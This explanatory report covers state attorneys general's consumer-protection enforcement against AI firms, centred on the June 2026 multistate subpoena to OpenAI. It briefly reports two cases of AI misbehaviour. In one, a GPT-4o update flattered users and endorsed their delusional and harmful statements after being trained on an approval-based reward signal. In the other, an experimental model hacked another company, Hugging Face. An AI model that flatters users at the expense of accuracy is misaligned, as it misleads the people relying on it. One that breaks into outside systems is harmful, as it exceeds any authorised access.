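# The June 2026 multistate investigation of OpenAI and state enforcement against AI companies

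## How state attorneys general use consumer-protection law

On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general served OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of state attorneys general. Some outlets put the coalition at 42. In October eight states sued the company. In cases like these, states rely mainly on consumer-protection statutes that ban unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade. These laws, which American lawyers call UDAP statutes, apply to trade generally, and most were passed decades before chatbots existed. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the allegations in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, have yet to be proved.

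### The office and its powers

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can investigate and sue companies on behalf of its residents. The federal Attorney General, who runs the Department of Justice, has no authority over the state officials. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) counts 56 state and territorial attorneys general. Voters elect them in 43 states and governors appoint them in five. Maine's legislators choose theirs by secret ballot, and Tennessee's supreme court appoints that state's. An elected attorney general generally needs nobody's permission to open a consumer case, but is accountable to voters.

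A state attorney general represents the state and its residents collectively. A family that blames a chatbot for a child's injury can complain to the attorney general, but the office won't act as the family's lawyer. The family has to bring its own suit if it wants damages.

State consumer-protection divisions are often small, ranging from two people to 45, according to Stempson (2018) in *Consumer Protection*, a chapter of NAAG's handbook on the office of attorney general. They have to choose their cases, and Stempson lists factors they may weigh: how many consumers a practice affects, how badly it affects them, whether they are vulnerable, how a win would affect the law, and even publicity. A popular chatbot that teenagers use would rank high on nearly all of these.

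None of this requires a new AI law, because legislators deliberately wrote the existing consumer-protection laws broadly. According to Open Casebook, a free online law textbook, states passed them after the Second World War, when it had become clear that the traditional common law was failing consumers in a growing economy. Enforcers have since applied them well beyond retail fraud. Cox, Widman and Totten (2018) found that state and federal enforcers used laws against unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP) more than any others to hold companies accountable for the Great Recession.

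Attorneys general have repeatedly told AI companies that existing laws apply to them. Massachusetts issued an advisory in April 2024, and Troutman Pepper's *Massachusetts AG Issues Advisory on AI and Consumer Protection Laws* (2024) interpreted it as a signal that states would use existing law wherever a clear AI framework was missing. California and New Jersey later issued advisories too, according to the law firm Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025). Connecticut followed in February 2026 with a memorandum covering its unfair-trade-practices act and its civil rights, privacy and antitrust laws (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These advisories give companies notice of how each office interprets existing law, but they do not create new law, and a court may interpret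 the existing law differently.

At least one state has gone beyond advisories and used its consumer-protection law in a case involving AI. When 21 attorneys general wrote jointly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, in July 2026, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) cited its 2025 settlement with a student-loan company. According to the office, the lender had screened applicants with discriminatory AI technology, and the settlement rested on chapter 93A of the Massachusetts General Laws, the state's ordinary UDAP statute.

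The main complaint about these laws is their breadth, which is also what makes them useful. Silverman and Wilson argue in *State Attorney General Enforcement of Unfair or Deceptive Acts and Practices Laws* that open-ended terms such as "unfair" and "deceptive" give attorneys general sweeping power, but they acknowledge that most offices use it responsibly. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and policy, recognises the same power but favours its use, arguing that having attorneys general enforce existing law is the best chance of protecting AI users without unduly slowing innovation. How much the laws' breadth should worry a company depends on what a state has to prove.

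### Deception and unfairness

NAAG's *Consumer Protection 101* describes state laws that, depending on the jurisdiction, prohibit "unfair, misleading, unconscionable, and deceptive" practices. Although the wording varies, many states look to federal law for guidance, so the federal tests are a reasonable place to start. In Massachusetts, for instance, Chapter 93A directs courts to be guided by how the FTC and the federal courts interpret the federal ban.

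Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as "safe for teenagers". Its filter catches talk of self-harm in short conversations, but the company's own testers have found that it often fails in long ones, and the company has told nobody.

Deception, under the test that the FTC set out in a policy statement of 1983, has three elements:

1. The company makes a representation, leaves something out, or engages in some other practice. Here it has done the first two: it published the slogan and kept quiet about the test results.
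2. That is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. If the company aims the advertisement at a particular group, the question is how a reasonable member of that group would take it. A parent would probably take "safe for teenagers" to mean that somebody had checked, and that the checks had gone well.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do. Claims about safety nearly always pass, since safety is the reason a parent would pick this chatbot over another.

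Under this test, the state does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a particular teenager came to harm, though some states require proof of knowledge or intent before a court can impose penalties. The company can argue that "safe" is puffery, a vague boast that no sensible buyer treats as fact. It can point to a warning, which helps much more if it is prominent on the sign-up page than if it appears deep in the terms of service. It can also produce test results that support the claim. The testers' report is therefore the most important document in the case, and the state needs a subpoena to see it.

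It is harder to say whether a chatbot's false answers can count as deception by the company. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which these errors, called hallucinations, would not in themselves raise an issue under federal consumer-protection law, because they come from the limits of the technology and not from a design decision. The 21 attorneys general cautioned against such a broad rule. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office wrote on their behalf that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, and that any remaining errors would then stem from design choices. Both sides agree that consumers rely on the companies' own public statements and that the law can hold companies to them, so those statements are the obvious basis for a conventional case. The letter cites published safety statements by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, though the attorneys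 general took no position on whether they were accurate.

If the company had never run the advertisement, deception would be much harder to show, and the state would turn to unfairness. Under the federal statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Self-harm is plainly a substantial injury. Distress or emotional dependence is less certain to qualify, because the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness treats risks to health and safety as sufficient but says that emotional impact ordinarily is not. The state would argue that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury because neither a teenager nor a parent could know that the filter weakens as a conversation goes on. That argument would be much weaker if the company offered parental controls that worked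 and were easy for parents to find.

Such a case would probably depend on the weighing of benefits. The company would call witnesses on how much the chatbot helps with homework or loneliness, and on how often a stricter filter would block harmless conversations. The state would respond that the chatbot should be compared with the same chatbot using a better filter, and would have to show that such a filter was feasible at a tolerable cost. Showing this would require engineers and internal data, whereas a deception case can often rest on an advertisement and one memo that contradicts it.

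Some states apply a looser test of unfairness. Connecticut's courts have long asked whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers. A state can win without meeting all three criteria, so the same conduct can be unfair in one state and lawful in another.

Kentucky's 2026 complaint against Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI, resembles the invented one. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky alleges that the company misled parents and minors by presenting the service as safe and age-appropriate, and that the service's design exposed minors to harm. Lawyers at O'Melveny, a firm with a practice in attorney general investigations, wrote the article,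 and they expect other states to copy Kentucky's legal theories.

### From complaint to outcome

An action usually begins with consumer complaints or a press report. Attorney general offices routinely receive complaints and mediate many of them, though NAAG notes that mediation depends on the business cooperating voluntarily. A company can often resolve a small matter at this stage with a refund or a corrected advertisement. When the complaints suggest a pattern, the office may open an investigation, and the company may not learn of it until it receives a subpoena.

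Many state attorneys general can use an investigative subpoena, or civil investigative demand, to require documents, written answers and sworn statements before filing a lawsuit, according to Stempson. An ordinary plaintiff has to sue first, and usually has to survive a motion to dismiss, before getting the other side's internal documents. Mondaq's *Old Laws, New Tricks* notes that Connecticut's attorney general can also enter a business's premises. In Massachusetts, the attorney general needs only to believe that someone has broken or is breaking the state's consumer-protection act.

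A company that receives such a demand can comply, negotiate, or go to court. In Massachusetts, it has 21 days, or until the compliance date if that is sooner, to ask a judge to modify the demand or set it aside. Companies usually argue that the subject lies outside the attorney general's authority, that the requests are too vague or burdensome, or that they cover privileged communications with lawyers. Judges tend to defer to investigators, reasoning that an investigation is meant to find out whether there is a case. Some companies litigate anyway. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* teaches the subject through *Madison Equities v. Attorney General*, a dispute over one of these demands that reached the Minnesota Supreme Court in 2021. If a company ignores the demand, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it, and a company that defies the court's order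 risks contempt.

Most companies negotiate the scope of a subpoena, since fighting it in court may put a confidential investigation on the public record. A first draft may ask for every document about teenage safety over five years. The two sides then negotiate whose email to search, which dates and search terms to use, and what to deliver first. With a chatbot, the difficult item is likely to be the conversation logs, which are the best evidence of what users saw but also contain a lot of their private information. The company can offer a sample or remove names.

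The company then hands over the requested material, normally in batches over months. It may withhold privileged documents and ask for confidential treatment of trade secrets, but it must not destroy anything relevant. Employees may have to testify under oath, with a lawyer present. In Massachusetts, Chapter 93A bars the attorney general from disclosing the material outside the office without the company's consent or a court's permission, except in papers the office files in court. This restriction is one reason the public often learns little between news of a subpoena and news of a lawsuit.

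The investigation ends in closure, a settlement or a lawsuit. The office can close it without an announcement, and closure is not a finding that the company did nothing wrong. Before the office decides to sue, the company's lawyers will normally try to talk it out of doing so. In Massachusetts, the attorney general must usually give the company at least five days' notice and an opportunity to confer before suing. The state loses some of its advantage once it files suit, because the company can move to dismiss, demand documents from the state and make it prove its case. Losing can also be expensive for the state. Washington's attorney general was ordered to pay $4.2 million in fees in a consumer case, according to a 2023 news report on the casebook's reading list.

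### When states investigate together

A multistate investigation is an inquiry that several attorneys general run together. It has no legal status of its own, no joint statute and no official minimum number of members, and any subpoena rests on the law of the state that issues it. The offices work together by agreement and through habits of cooperation built up over about thirty years.

In the usual structure Stempson describes, one or more lead states do most of the work with help from an executive committee of other states, and the remaining participants contribute less. The lead states typically draft the requests, review the documents, talk to the company's lawyers and report back to the others. The number of participating states is therefore a much better indication of political support than of how many lawyers are reading documents.

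A confidentiality rule like the one in Massachusetts would stop an office from simply forwarding a company's files to a colleague in Ohio, so investigators commonly ask the company to let them share the files if every recipient keeps them confidential. The states also sign agreements with each other to protect their internal drafts and legal analysis. The company has a reason to consent, because it may otherwise face forty separate subpoenas with forty deadlines.

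Negotiating jointly suits both the states and the defendant. Stempson notes that multistate cases can begin when defendants ask to resolve all state and federal claims at once. The states gain combined staff and consistent terms, and may obtain relief that one state could not get alone.

Each attorney general in a multistate investigation can still sue or settle separately. *State AGs and Consumer Protection*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes how North Carolina settled its own lawsuit against the e-cigarette maker JUUL while a related multistate investigation was still going on. A state with strong evidence or impatient voters may see no reason to wait for the others, and a company that settles with thirty states can still face a trial in another.

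### What a state can obtain

NAAG lists the possible remedies as injunctions, specific performance, civil penalties, suspension or loss of a licence, restitution and attorneys' fees. In its Character.AI case, Kentucky is also asking for disgorgement, which would make the company give up profits from the alleged violations.

A civil penalty goes to the state and is separate from any compensation to victims. Statutes set it per violation, up to $5,000 each in Massachusetts, so the total depends heavily on what a court counts as one violation. Restitution gives consumers back what they lost, so it works better for a fraudulent subscription than for a free chatbot, whose users paid nothing a court could refund.

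An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a temporary one can apply while the case is pending. For the hypothetical chatbot, a court might order the company to drop the slogan, publish its test results, or keep minors out of long conversations until the filter works. An injunction is the one remedy that could change how a company builds its product. It is also the hardest remedy for a judge to write, because the technical requirements must be clear enough to enforce against software that the company may replace within months.

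Many cases end in an agreement, and its form affects what happens if the company breaks it. In an assurance of voluntary compliance, also called an assurance of discontinuance, the state files no complaint, although many states require the parties to file the assurance itself in court. A breach typically counts as prima facie evidence of a violation, which means it proves the violation unless the company can rebut it. In a consent decree, the state files a complaint, often on the same day as the settlement, and a judge enters the agreed terms as an order. Breaking that order can be contempt of court. Stempson explains that even a joint settlement usually requires a separate filing in each state, unless there is a federal partner or another basis for filing in federal court.

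Toyota's 2013 settlement with 30 attorneys general shows what such a deal can include. The states had alleged that Toyota failed to warn regulators and drivers about sudden, uncontrolled acceleration. Toyota paid the states $29 million and provided additional restitution to consumers. It also agreed not to resell vehicles with safety defects or misrepresent vehicle safety, and to change how it monitored the safety of its certified used cars.

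## The June 2026 subpoena to OpenAI

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI and had served the company with a subpoena that day. The states had announced nothing. Almost everything the public knows about the investigation comes from the Journal's story, an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters, and OpenAI.

### How the news came out

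At 7:32 that evening, Reuters relayed the story, adding that it could not yet verify it and that OpenAI had not responded (Méndez, 2026, *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of state attorneys general, WSJ reports*). Within about an hour, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg that the company was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*). By 9:03, Reuters had its own unnamed source, who described what the subpoena asked for and said that New York's attorney general had sent it (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026, *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*).

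OpenAI said on Saturday that it had received the subpoena the day before, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, which draws on a New York Times story. The Associated Press (AP) emailed a dozen state attorneys general the same day to ask for details, and none had replied when Condon (2026) wrote the agency's report, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. On Monday the company again confirmed that it was working with the states' offices, according to Miller (2026) in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*, written for the legal news service MLex.

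The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) dates the Journal's story to Thursday, but both Reuters items date it to Friday, which fits the date of service.

OpenAI has confirmed that the subpoena exists, but its contents are less certain because the reports describe the document without reproducing it. The Journal's reporters had seen it, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026), a wire story that relays the Journal's account. A subpoena like this normally contains definitions, numbered requests, a deadline and the period that the documents should cover, but the reports give none of these. The period would be especially useful because it would show whether the states are mainly interested in how ChatGPT works now or in versions that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

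### What the states asked for

The Reuters source listed advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, activities related to minors and seniors, deep learning models and internal company policies. The Journal's list, as Bernama quotes it, also includes "model sycophancy", a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Only the Journal reports that item, but it is a good source because it has seen the subpoena.

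The table below shows what each part of the demand would probably cover and how a state might use it. These are inferences from the nine subject names and the legal tests for deception and unfairness. The states have not said which theories they are pursuing.

| Subject | Documents it would probably reach | Theory it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Marketing copy, app-store descriptions and the evidence behind safety claims; rules for advertisements inside ChatGPT | Deception |
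| Engagement and retention | Product experiments, usage targets, studies of very heavy users | Unfairness |
| Consumer data | Privacy notices, and records of what the company keeps, shares or uses for training | Deception |
| Health data | Rules for storing and using medical conversations; any use of them for advertising | Deception or unfairness |
| Minors | Tests of age prediction, figures on parental controls, reports of harm | Deception or unfairness |
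| Seniors | Research on older users, complaints from them or their families | Deception or unfairness |
| Deep learning models | Training records, evaluations before release, known failure rates | Unfairness |
| Sycophancy | Measurements of flattery, decisions to release or withdraw a model | Deception or unfairness |
| Company policies | Launch rules, escalation procedures, records of exceptions | Deception |

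"Advertising" could mean the way OpenAI promotes ChatGPT, which is how The Next Web reads it, or the advertisements OpenAI shows to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI told the AP that it had disallowed advertising that targets children, so it evidently considers the second meaning relevant. A case about promotion would examine whether OpenAI had evidence for any safety claims it made. A case about the advertisements shown to users would examine whether users understand how those advertisements are chosen, and whether anything they tell the chatbot affects the choice.

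The request for company policies probably matters most to a deception case. A policy is rarely unlawful in itself, but it can help show that a company misled the public. For example, if a company says publicly that it tests every model for self-harm risks before release, the state can compare that promise with launch records showing that managers waived the test twice to meet a deadline.

A claim based on engagement is harder for the states to make. Nearly every consumer business measures how often customers return, and consumer-protection law does not forbid products that people like using. To prove unfairness, the states would need to link a particular design choice to a particular injury. An experiment might show, for instance, that a feature mainly increased use among people who were already talking to the chatbot for hours a day and describing distress. Even then, the company could answer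 that these users chose to continue and valued the conversations. The states' case would be much stronger if the company's own researchers had recommended against the feature.

Sycophancy has a better documented history. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (theinnovationattorney, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, connects the request to OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The updated model endorsed harmful and delusional statements by users. OpenAI withdrew the update four days later and attributed the behaviour to a reward signal based on users' approval, which had weakened the controls that kept the model accurate. The commentator argues that releasing such a product without adequate testing may be an unfair practice towards every user who received a sycophantic answer on something important.

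That theory is plausible, but an unfairness claim requires substantial injury, and most flattering answers injure nobody. A user who hears that a mediocre poem is brilliant loses very little. The state would have to focus on people who acted on what the model told them, for example by stopping a medication, or show that the update made such outcomes likely across a very large number of conversations. It could more easily show that the injury was not reasonably avoidable, since users have no way to tell that a model has become more agreeable since last week. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update limits the harm, but it also suggests that the company could have found the problem earlier.

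The data requests would support the most conventional case. Enforcers have treated broken privacy promises as deception for decades, and consumer-protection offices are used to comparing a company's privacy notice with its actual practice. The requests probably mention health data separately because people tell chatbots things they would once have told only a doctor. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) notes that conversational systems invite users to disclose medical concerns and emotional distress in a way that search engines do not. HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not consumers who describe symptoms to a chatbot, which leaves much of this area to state law.

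The subpoena names minors and seniors, which affects both legal tests. A deception claim could depend on how a reasonable parent or older person understood what OpenAI told them, and a 13-year-old is less able than an adult to avoid an injury. For minors, the most useful documents may be those showing the error rates of OpenAI's age-prediction system, which estimates whether a user is under 18. Any such system will mistake some children for adults. The state would want to know how many, and what OpenAI knew about the rate when it told parents the system was in place.

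"Deep learning models" is the vaguest subject and could be the most intrusive. A broad reading would cover how OpenAI trains its models, which it guards as a trade secret. Lawyers on both sides will probably have narrowed the request to evaluations of specific risks in specific versions of ChatGPT. This request also comes closest to overseeing OpenAI as a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, but the reported list does not include weapons, hacking or the loss of human control over a model. Some documents on those dangers might fall under this request, but the states would have to explain what the documents have to do with consumers.

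### New York's legal basis

The reports do not name the statute the subpoena cites. Since New York's attorney general issued it, it must rest on New York law, and the obvious candidates are section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law and section 349 of its General Business Law. Both allow the attorney general to gather evidence and issue subpoenas before suing.

Section 63(12) lets the attorney general sue anyone who engages in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in carrying on a business. Letitia James, who has held the office since 2019, used it for her civil fraud case against Donald Trump and his company. Three features would make it useful against a chatbot developer:

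1. "Fraud" has a wide meaning here. The statute lists deception, misrepresentation, concealment and suppression among its forms, and New York courts have asked whether conduct has the capacity or tendency to deceive. The state does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anybody relied on what it said.
2. "Repeated" is easy to satisfy, because the statute counts conduct that affects more than one person.
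3. "Illegal" brings in other laws, including federal ones. New York has since November 2025 required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, for example. Repeated breaches of that law could support a claim under section 63(12), although OpenAI could dispute that ChatGPT is a companion as the law defines it.

The remedies are an injunction, restitution and damages. Section 349, New York's UDAP statute, adds civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, and section 349-c allows up to $10,000 more when the victim is 65 or older. The larger penalty may be one reason the subpoena includes a question about seniors, although many other states would also be interested in the answer.

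Until February 2026, section 349 banned deceptive practices but not unfair ones, which made New York's statute weaker than those of most of the states it works with. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, now lets the attorney general also sue over unfair and abusive practices. Private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception. The act's definition of unfairness follows the federal test. A practice is abusive if, among other things, it takes unreasonable advantage of someone's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act in those interests.

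The last of these could suit a chatbot case better than unfairness does. A person who has confided in ChatGPT every night for months may well rely on it, and a state could argue that a company takes advantage of that reliance by training its model to please users. OpenAI would reply that it never agreed to act in the user's interests as a doctor or financial adviser does. No court has settled the question for AI because the provision is too new.

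New York courts presume that a law creating new liability applies only to later conduct, and OpenAI released and withdrew the GPT-4o update in April 2025, ten months before the amendment took effect. For that episode, New York would have to argue deception, or illegality under section 63(12), or leave the unfairness claim to a state whose law already covered it. This is a practical reason to investigate as a coalition, since the same document can support a claim in Colorado but not in New York.

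OpenAI could have asked a New York court to quash or narrow the subpoena, but it would have been unlikely to succeed. New York courts presume that the attorney general acts in good faith, and mainly ask whether the documents are reasonably related to a legitimate investigation. Objecting to the breadth of one request, such as the one on deep learning models, would have had a better chance than objecting to the whole subpoena.

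### Forty-two states?

Much of the coverage puts the coalition at 42 attorneys general, but the number has no confirmed source. The Next Web and theinnovationattorney both give it without attribution. Tom's Hardware has it in the headline, but the article refers only to "a coalition".

News organisations that did their own reporting were less specific. Reuters and Bloomberg referred to a coalition without giving a number. The AP wrote "several states", as did the ABA Journal in its summary of the New York Times. Mealha (2026), in *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push*, noted three days after the subpoena that OpenAI had not confirmed which states besides New York were taking part. A search found no attorney general's statement or securities filing that gives the number.

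Bernama's story is the best evidence for 42 because it credits the figure to the Journal. But the story also says "the 42 state attorneys general" sent a letter to OpenAI and its competitors. That letter is separate from the subpoena. A group of state attorneys general sent it in December 2025 to 13 named AI businesses, including OpenAI, about sycophantic and delusional outputs. In *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, Harvey (2026) treats the letter's senders and the states behind the subpoena as one group, writing that "the same 42-state coalition" had sent the letter.

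The figure of 42 most likely comes from the letter. The Journal mentioned the letter as background, and other writers may have applied its number of signatories to the subpoena. If the Journal had reported that 42 attorneys general were behind the subpoena, that would have been the most striking number in the story, and it would be odd for Reuters to leave it out of its summary on Friday evening. This isn't proof, because the Journal may have given the figure for both groups, and many of the attorneys general who signed the letter would have had good reason to join the investigation.

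However, the states that sign one document in a multistate investigation don't necessarily sign the next. Colorado and Tennessee led a multistate investigation of TikTok, the video app, that began in 2022. When they asked a court in March 2023 to make TikTok preserve and hand over internal communications, 46 attorneys general took part, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser leads state coalition asking court to order TikTok* (2023). In October 2024, 22 took part in a filing in the same investigation, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general seek court enforcement* (2024). Signing a letter or a brief takes an office very little effort, and the total counts only the offices that agreed to that document.

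Harvey calls this the broadest legal investigation that any state government has launched against an AI company, and theinnovationattorney makes a similar claim. Both claims are doubtful if the coalition has only a dozen members. The number of states matters less for what OpenAI has to produce, since a New York subpoena has the same legal force whether five states or 42 support it. It would matter more in a settlement, because a deal with a dozen states would leave the company exposed to legal action by the rest.

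The evidence on who leads the investigation is better. New York is certainly a leader. According to the ABA Journal's summary, the Times reported that New York and Colorado were among the leading states, and Colorado had already run the TikTok investigation. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* instead names New York and California, but cites no source. California may well be involved, since OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and the Times's word "among" allows for more than two leaders. But that one sentence in ConsumerAffairs is the only evidence that California is a leader, so it is safer to name Colorado alongside New York.

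### The stock offering

On 8 June, four days before the subpoena, OpenAI disclosed that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO). A source told Reuters that the offering could come as early as September and value the company at up to $1 trillion. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's last funding round, in March, valued the company at $852 billion.

A company planning an IPO files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. It can first submit drafts confidentially for SEC staff to review before investors or competitors see them, but it must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. When OpenAI filed, Fortune (2026) noted that the company had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making.

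On 12 May, Montana's attorney general and nine others had asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings carefully ahead of its public offering, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They were worried about reported overlaps between chief executive Sam Altman's personal investments and companies that did business with OpenAI. They argued that state pension funds would probably hold the stock through pooled investments, whether or not the funds wanted it. Their complaint was about conflicts of interest, not ChatGPT's users. Nothing in the reports shows that the June coalition timed its subpoena around the IPO.

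The subpoena's timing complicated the offering. The Next Web and Harvey both write that OpenAI will have to disclose the investigation in its S-1. theinnovationattorney cites Item 103 of the SEC's Regulation S-K as the legal basis, which requires a company to describe material legal proceedings. This is a little too definite, because Item 103 covers only pending proceedings and those that a company knows a government authority is contemplating. Federal judges in New York have held that an investigation alone does not qualify until the authority makes known that it is considering a suit or charges. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June, is a pending proceeding, but a request for documents may not be one.

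OpenAI would very probably disclose the subpoena anyway. A prospectus also has to describe the main risks of the investment. If a company warns that regulators "may" investigate when they already have, investors could claim it misled them. The banks that sell the shares can also be liable for misstatements, so they would have reason to insist on disclosure.

The greater difficulty is that OpenAI would have to tell investors in its prospectus how safe ChatGPT is and what could go wrong with it, while giving state investigators its internal documents on the same subject. Any discrepancy between the prospectus and those documents would become evidence. New York's attorney general can also use the Martin Act to pursue securities fraud without proving intent, though the state lost at trial in 2019 when it used the act to accuse Exxon Mobil of misleading investors about the costs of climate regulation.

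theinnovationattorney argues that a court order is a bigger risk to OpenAI's valuation than a fine, because an order on age verification, engagement features or training would change the product that investors are paying for. That seems right for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The risk also gives OpenAI a motive to settle before it sells shares, and gives the states some leverage they would not have over a company with no planned offering.

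OpenAI then delayed the offering, which eased the pressure. On 25 June Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027 because technology stocks had become volatile (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers*, 2026). Four days later *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) linked the possible delay to Altman's wish for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September Altman said that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had lowered both targets because investors were less interested than it had expected.

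The June reports attribute the delay to market conditions and the price Altman wanted. Estrada's headline places the delay amid growing fears about AI safety, a broader matter than one subpoena. OpenAI's advisers may have considered the investigation, but there is no evidence that it changed the date.

### The investigation since June

A search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no reports of later steps in this investigation, such as a court fight over the subpoena, a settlement or an announcement that the states had closed the matter. The lack of coverage is weak evidence of how far the states have got, because most of what follows a subpoena happens in private.

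The multistate investigation is easy to confuse with other state actions from the same months. In August, Alabama issued its own subpoena over an experimental OpenAI model's hacking of Hugging Face, another AI company (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). That inquiry follows a separate multistate letter. Eight states sued OpenAI in October. The June reports name too few coalition members to show how many of the eight belonged, and a suit by some members would not end the investigation for the others.

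Six months is also a short time for a case of this kind. Within about a year of starting their investigation of TikTok, the states were in court asking for documents that they said the company had not preserved or produced. They were still asking in October 2024, when more than a dozen attorneys general sued the company. If the OpenAI investigation moved at the same pace, any lawsuits would arrive around the beginning of 2029, and by then OpenAI would probably have replaced every model the subpoena covers.

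## OpenAI's public response

OpenAI responded publicly to the subpoena with one short statement, which a spokesperson gave to news organisations on 12 and 13 June. In part of it, OpenAI discusses the investigation and promises very little. The rest lists what OpenAI has done to protect children and people in distress. That list matters more legally, because the states can check its factual claims.

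### The June statement

According to Bloomberg Law, the spokesperson said that OpenAI takes "the concerns raised by state attorneys general seriously" and would "engage constructively with their offices". The published parts of the statement don't identify the states or the documents they want. No report says that OpenAI refused to identify them, and the states may also have preferred not to disclose these details, since they usually keep investigations confidential.

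OpenAI's promise to engage adds little, since the subpoena already obliges the company to respond. "Constructively" suggests that it would rather negotiate than litigate, but leaves open how much it will hand over and how soon. OpenAI could keep its promise and act in good faith while asking the states to drop the request about deep learning models, withholding its lawyers' advice, demanding confidentiality for its training methods and denying that it broke any law.

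Better evidence of cooperation would come from steps taken in private, such as offering engineers for interviews before anyone demands them or signing a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit for suing while the two sides talk. No public information shows whether OpenAI has taken either step.

The statement that Condon quotes is more specific about safety. OpenAI said it had built age prediction, released tools for parents and disallowed advertising that targets children. It also said ChatGPT directs people in difficulty to "real-world resources and trusted human contacts". These claims are about "today's ChatGPT" and don't cover the earlier versions that the states may be investigating.

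### Age prediction

OpenAI set out its plan for age prediction in *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025) and began the rollout on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model weighs the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and patterns of use, and can also consider the general topics of conversation. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, depictions of self-harm and some other material. An adult whom the model mistakes for a teenager can lift the limits by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

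OpenAI says it applies the safer settings when it is unsure of someone's age. It repeated this on 1 June in its reply to Florida's lawsuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026).

OpenAI's help article *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The best public figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Journal reported that the system "at times" misclassified roughly 12% of minors as adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same percentage. The Decoder also puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week. If the rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would get the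 adult version. The real number may well be lower, because teenagers who give their true age at sign-up get the protections without any prediction.

OpenAI could catch more minors by having the system classify users as minors on weaker evidence, but this would also put more adults in the teen version. Some adults have already been placed there, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. To judge the system, investigators would need to know how often it misses minors and how often it misclassifies adults, with both rates measured on the same version at the same setting.

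For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute, a unit of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over many days, none of these accounts moved to the teen version, even when testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. Adult testers may not behave much like teenagers, which could mislead a model that draws on patterns of use. Still, ignoring a user who says they are 13 is hard to reconcile with defaulting to safety when in doubt.

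### Parental controls and alerts

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, almost three years after it released ChatGPT. A parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation. The parent can then block ChatGPT at set hours, turn off features such as voice and image generation, and stop OpenAI from training models on the teenager's conversations. Either can end the link, but OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) acknowledges that users can bypass the guardrails if they try. It also says that OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware on its approach, so at least two state offices knew about these controls well before the subpoena.

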